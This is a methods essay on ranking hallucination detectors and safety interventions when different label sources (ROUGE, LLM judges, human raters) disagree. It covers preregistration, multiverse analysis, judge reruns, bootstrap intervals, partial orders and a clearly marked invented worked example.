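A report should first define the construct being labeled, because the definition determines which label sources are admissible. "Hallucination" is too vague to label, but defining it as "the answer makes at least one false claim, and refusals don't count" settles two questions on which earlier studies differed. If two sources measure different constructs, such as whether the model was prompted to deceive and whether it believed its statement was false, researchers should publish a separate ranking for each. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests language models on marketing ideas, similarly recommends stating what a judge is meant to reward and disclosing its criteria.

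### Fixing the sources beforehand

The best evidence for the second step comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) took 37 labeling tasks from published research, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labeled the texts, with at least five prompts per task. The researchers then used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each result with the result from reference labels, which came from people or from known answers.

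At least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed none. Where the reference labels showed a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed its direction in 68.3%. Using only the seven best models lowered the 94.4% figure to 69.7%.

These percentages count a hypothesis if any combination gives the wrong result, so they measure how often a researcher could get a wrong result by searching for one. An ordinary choice misled about 31% of the time for the best models. A thorough search would find false differences even with much better labelers. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 tests, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99%. The real tests were not independent, because they used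 the same texts, but their false positive rates were also much higher, averaging 26% to 33% depending on the model. Some of the "false" differences may be real, with too few reference labels to detect them.

Comparing two safety interventions also means testing whether the share of texts with a given label differs between two groups. A developer who tries a dozen judge prompts and reports the one that most favors a new intervention is doing what Baumann and colleagues call LLM hacking. This can happen without bad intent, if someone keeps adjusting a prompt until the results look sensible and stops when the new method is ahead. Zhang's results with 12 reasonable prompts show how much the choice of prompt can affect the result.

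Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models, prompts and settings before the analysis and report every combination they tested. Registering a single combination prevents researchers from searching for one that gives a favorable result, but the result still depends on one arbitrary choice. Multiverse analysis addresses this by running every defensible combination and reporting all the results.

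*Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (Bell, Kampman and colleagues, 2022) credits Steegen and colleagues with introducing multiverse analysis in psychology. Steegen and colleagues reran a disputed study on whether women's political preferences vary with the menstrual cycle and relationship status, and found that the result depended heavily on choices such as how to define "single". Bell and colleagues applied the method to a dispute over two algorithms for training neural networks. Which algorithm did better depended almost entirely on the learning rate, the size of each training step. Researchers who had tested different learning rates could therefore have reached opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

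*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four steps: list the decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove implausible combinations, and analyze the rest. A hallucination study might consider nine labelers: three ROUGE cutoffs, plus two LLM judges with three prompts each. Two ways of counting refusals double that to 18 labeling procedures. If one of the cutoffs is 1.0, it fails every answer whose wording differs from the reference, so the researcher should probably remove it, leaving 16 procedures.

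Multiverse analysis can also strengthen a finding. In one of Linde and colleagues' case studies, the original paper found that news outlets in countries that trade more with China cover it more. All 144 combinations gave an estimate in the same direction, although some intervals included zero.

A researcher could fill the list of combinations with ones that favor a preferred method, so Linde and colleagues recommend registering the list in advance. For the same reason, researchers should commit to their label sources before they see how any method ranks.

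### Reruns and intervals

Every label source has to label the same outputs, or a change in ranking could come from the outputs instead of the labels. For detectors, every source labels the same answers, and the detector scores stay the same. For interventions, every source labels all the responses from every method.

LLM judges need an extra control because their verdicts can change when they are rerun on the same inputs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then reran the judge with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. On a leaderboard of 28 models, three identical runs ranked the same model 11th, 7th and 11th.

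The reruns also help separate the effect of new instructions from the judge's run-to-run variation. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts. Rerunning the two versions of the judge without any changes altered about 20% of outcomes, so the new instructions added only 6.7 percentage points. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of alternative judge setups in advance, rerunning each one unchanged, and reporting how often outcomes change between setups and between reruns.

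A paired bootstrap shows how much the gap between two methods depends on the sample of outputs. The researcher draws as many outputs as the data set contains, at random and with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each output keeps all its labels and both methods' scores. The researcher recalculates the gap for each of perhaps 10,000 such draws and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Pairing usually narrows this range, because a draw with many hard questions tends to lower both methods' scores, which changes the gap less than lowering only one would.

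If several outputs belong to one question, each bootstrap draw should select whole questions. Otherwise the sample looks larger than it is. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, follows this rule. Its judges compare each pair of ideas in both orders, and the two verdicts count as a single case. Generalized linear mixed models, a family of regression models, are an alternative to the bootstrap. Using results from 22 language models, NIST found that mixed models often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

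In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) recommends that a claim that one AI agent beats another state who or what judged success, give an interval for the gap, and name the smallest gap that matters (two percentage points by default). Huang calls a comparison "verifier-sensitive" if expert labels and automatic labels produce different winners, and "underpowered" if the interval includes zero or the gap is too small to matter.

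On a benchmark of web agents, expert labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while a GPT-4o-mini judge's labels put GPT-4o first. The two agents' success rates differed by only 1.1 points on the expert labels, so noise could explain part of that change. Small gaps are also common on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten entries, Huang found 39 underpowered and only five stable. When the intervals were widened to cover all 45 comparisons at once, no gap was clearly different from zero. A researcher needs these wider intervals to make claims about a whole ranking rather than one pair chosen in advance.

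### An invented example with four detectors

Suppose that a researcher wants to compare four hallucination detectors, A to D, on 1,500 answers from one model. The researcher has chosen three label sources in advance: ROUGE, an LLM judge and human raters. All the figures in this example are invented. The table gives AUROCs, with ranks in parentheses:

| Detector | ROUGE | Judge | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
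| A | 0.84 (1) | 0.70 (3) | 0.69 (3) |
| B | 0.80 (2) | 0.76 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| C | 0.74 (3) | 0.73 (2) | 0.74 (2) |
| D | 0.60 (4) | 0.61 (4) | 0.60 (4) |

Four detectors form six pairs. Between ROUGE and the judge, four pairs keep their order and two reverse, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. The human labels produce the same order as the judge, so tau is 1 between those two and also 0.33 between ROUGE and the human labels.

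Listing the gaps shows which pairs are responsible. Assume that each gap has a margin of error of 0.025, which is realistic for this many answers:

| Gap | ROUGE | Judge | Human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | +0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 | Reverses |
| A minus C | +0.10 | −0.03 | −0.05 | Reverses |
| B minus C | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.01 | Same order, unclear on human labels |
| A minus D | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.09 | Same order |
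| B minus D | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.15 | Same order |
| C minus D | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.14 | Same order |

Both reversals involve A, and in each one, A's lead under one set of labels and its deficit under the other both exceed the margin of error. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the reversals, and the researcher should check whether A's scores depend on something that also causes ROUGE errors, such as answer length.

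A partial order is a ranking that leaves some pairs unplaced. Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, use one to compare training algorithms on several criteria. One algorithm ranks above another if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the others. If the criteria conflict, the two are incomparable. Treating label sources as the criteria gives this result for the detectors:

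- B ranks above C.
- A, B and C all rank above D.
- A has no place relative to B or C.

If there is a clear difference between methods A and B under every label source, but which method is better depends on the source, then the two are unranked rather than tied.

All three sources rank B above C, but that order is uncertain. On human labels, B leads by only 0.01, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.035. The sources also label the same answers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the sample happens to include questions that suit B, it can favor B under every source. B's leads under ROUGE and the judge are larger than the margin of error, but a shared bias could have inflated both. Distinguishing a true lead of 0.01 on human labels from chance would require a margin below 0.01, and so more than 9,000 answers. A stricter partial order, which requires a clear gap under every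 source, would determine only D's position.

The author could report the ranking this way: "A, B and C all beat D under ROUGE, judge and human labels for the same 1,500 answers. B scored above C under all three, but by only 0.01 on human labels (95% interval −0.015 to 0.035). A ranked first under ROUGE labels and third under judge and human labels."

### Checking disputed and undisputed answers

The raters in the example gave quick verdicts, so the researcher may want specialists to look more closely at some of the answers. Problems arise if the specialists check only the answers on which the sources disagree, and the researcher then changes those labels and recalculates the scores. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, issued in 2007 by the FDA, the US medicines regulator, includes a worked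 example of the problems. The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff* reports that a draft of the guidance called the practice inadequate on its own for evaluating a new test against an imperfect standard.

Checking only disputed answers misses any errors that all the sources share, as in the recheck of human-labeled summaries described earlier. Suppose three sources agree on 1,000 answers and disagree on 500. Specialists look up the facts for 100 randomly chosen answers from each group and find that the human raters were wrong on 20 of the sampled disputed answers and 5 of the sampled undisputed ones. The human raters therefore made an estimated 500 × 0.20 + 1,000 × 0.05 = 150 errors, or 10% of the answers. Checking only disputed answers would have missed a third of these errors. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits Meier with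 suggesting in 1998 that researchers also check a random sample of undisputed cases, and develops a way to analyze the results.

Releasing the labels lets other researchers repeat these checks. Baumann and colleagues recommend publishing the LLM and human labels, prompts, parameters and analysis code. Publishing each rater's labels separately goes beyond their recommendation, but readers need those labels to check whether combining them by a different rule would change the ranking.

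### Why not merge the sources into one ranking?

A partial order may frustrate a reader who wants to know which detector is best. *Creativity Benchmark* recommends reporting how much scores vary between judges, but also combining the judges by median rank or majority vote. In the invented example, the order of A and C depends on how the researcher combines the sources:

| Rule | A | C | Better detector |
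|---|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.743 | 0.737 | A |
| Average rank | 2.33 | 2.33 | Tie |
| Median rank | 3 | 2 | C |

The result also depends on which sources the researcher includes. C beats A by two votes to one, but adding another metric that penalizes long answers could tie the vote, even if that metric only repeats ROUGE's mistakes.

Merging rankings can also leave no overall winner. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on exam questions by accuracy, speed and output length. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote across the measures produces a cycle. Such cycles appeared in 51 of 57 exam subjects. Ordering models by average rank avoids cycles, but in 44 subjects, adding another model could reverse the order of two existing ones.

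Gordienko and colleagues searched for cases that went wrong, and their measures capture different qualities, so label sources for a single construct should cause fewer problems. They also show that majority voting works well when the individual rankings have certain regular patterns. But any sensible way of merging rankings should put one method above another if every source does (weak Pareto). A partial order keeps those comparisons without having to choose a merging rule.

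A researcher can still publish a merged ranking if the conflicting comparisons appear beside it. *What Proves You Wrong* does this for comparisons where the judge's verdict changes when the two ideas are swapped, because averaging the two verdicts would hide the conflict.

### Tau, top ranks and reversals

The full tables are too long for an abstract, so most authors will want a summary number. Tau is useful for comparing label sources across many methods, although it gives a swap at the bottom of the ranking the same weight as one at the top. Top-rank retention, which records whether the same method comes first, is more useful to someone who will use only one method. The pairwise reversal rate is the share of method pairs whose order changes between label sources.

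If there are no ties, the reversal rate equals (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.33 means that a third of the pairs changed order. The reversal rate is easier to understand than tau, but it adds information only if the author names the pairs or counts only reversals that are unlikely to be chance. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) take the second approach in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*. They compared six language models as judges in eight languages and found statistically significant reversals in 7 of 15 pairs. When researchers compare more than two sources or languages, readers also need to know how many, because each additional one gives a pair another chance to reverse.

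Top-rank retention can differ even when tau is the same. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the ROUGE and judge rankings had a tau of 0.73 in two settings, but the top detector changed in only one of them. However, top-rank retention treats a swap between two nearly equal leaders as a complete failure. The loss from choosing the wrong leader shows how much the swap matters. In the invented example, someone who chose A over B because of A's ROUGE score would lose 0.06 of AUROC on human labels.

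Tau can also be limited to difficult comparisons. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates it only for pairs of chatbots with similar human ratings, leaving out pairs whose ratings are too uncertain to order. Automatic rankings agreed with human ones much less on these pairs. An abstract is probably most informative if it gives the top method under each label source, the loss from choosing the wrong one, and the number of clear reversals.

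### Weak sources, shared errors and cost

One objection to the procedure is that a bad label source should have no influence on the ranking, yet a partial order lets any single source block a comparison. A source that labeled each answer by coin flip would contradict the others on about half of the pairs and leave those pairs unranked. Adding a source can remove comparisons that the existing sources agree on, but it can't settle a conflict between them. A researcher could therefore hide an unwelcome result by including a poor source.

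Researchers should exclude a bad source by a rule they set in advance, such as a minimum accuracy on each method's outputs in a human-labeled sample, and not because of the ranking it produces. If ROUGE failed such a test in the invented example, the judge and human labels would give a complete order of B, C, A and D, though B's lead over C would still be unclear. If earlier papers had used ROUGE, its results would still be worth reporting because they would explain why A had looked best.

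Another option is to give better sources more weight. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) combines 20 judges of varying quality, using a statistical model that can learn systematic differences between them. But without correct labels, the weights can depend only on patterns in the judges' verdicts. As with human raters, a judge that doesn't share the majority's mistakes may look unreliable.

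A second objection is that sources may agree because they make the same mistakes, and the procedure can't rule this out. In the example, all three sources gave the same wrong label to an estimated 50 answers, and those errors could favor the same detector under every source. Authors can estimate how common such errors are by checking answers on which all the sources agree. It also helps to choose sources that are likely to make different mistakes, so a specialist who looks up the facts adds more than a second similarity metric would. Even then, authors should say that a ranking held "under these three sources", not that it is independent of the labels.

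The third objection is cost. Changing the labels doesn't require new outputs or detector scores, so the only added expense of another LLM judge is generating its verdicts. Running two judges twice on 1,500 answers takes 6,000 verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten reasoning models on sentiment, toxicity and factual accuracy, and found that lowering the models' reasoning effort didn't affect their accuracy or leniency. The choice of model caused more variation than anything else they tested. On a small budget, researchers should probably try a second judge model before a second prompt, although Zhang's results suggest that prompt wording matters a good deal for borderline harm.

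Researchers also don't have to run every defensible combination. Linde and colleagues suggest registering a "mini-multiverse" of the most important ones in advance.

Human labels cost the most, but a small random sample of them can still support some of the conclusions. With 200 human-labeled answers instead of 1,500, the margin of error in the invented example would grow from 0.025 to about 0.07. That would be small enough to show that D is the worst detector, since every other detector leads it by at least 0.09 on human labels, but too large to order the other three. A researcher who can't afford any human labels can still publish the judge's ranking if they state which judge and prompt produced it.
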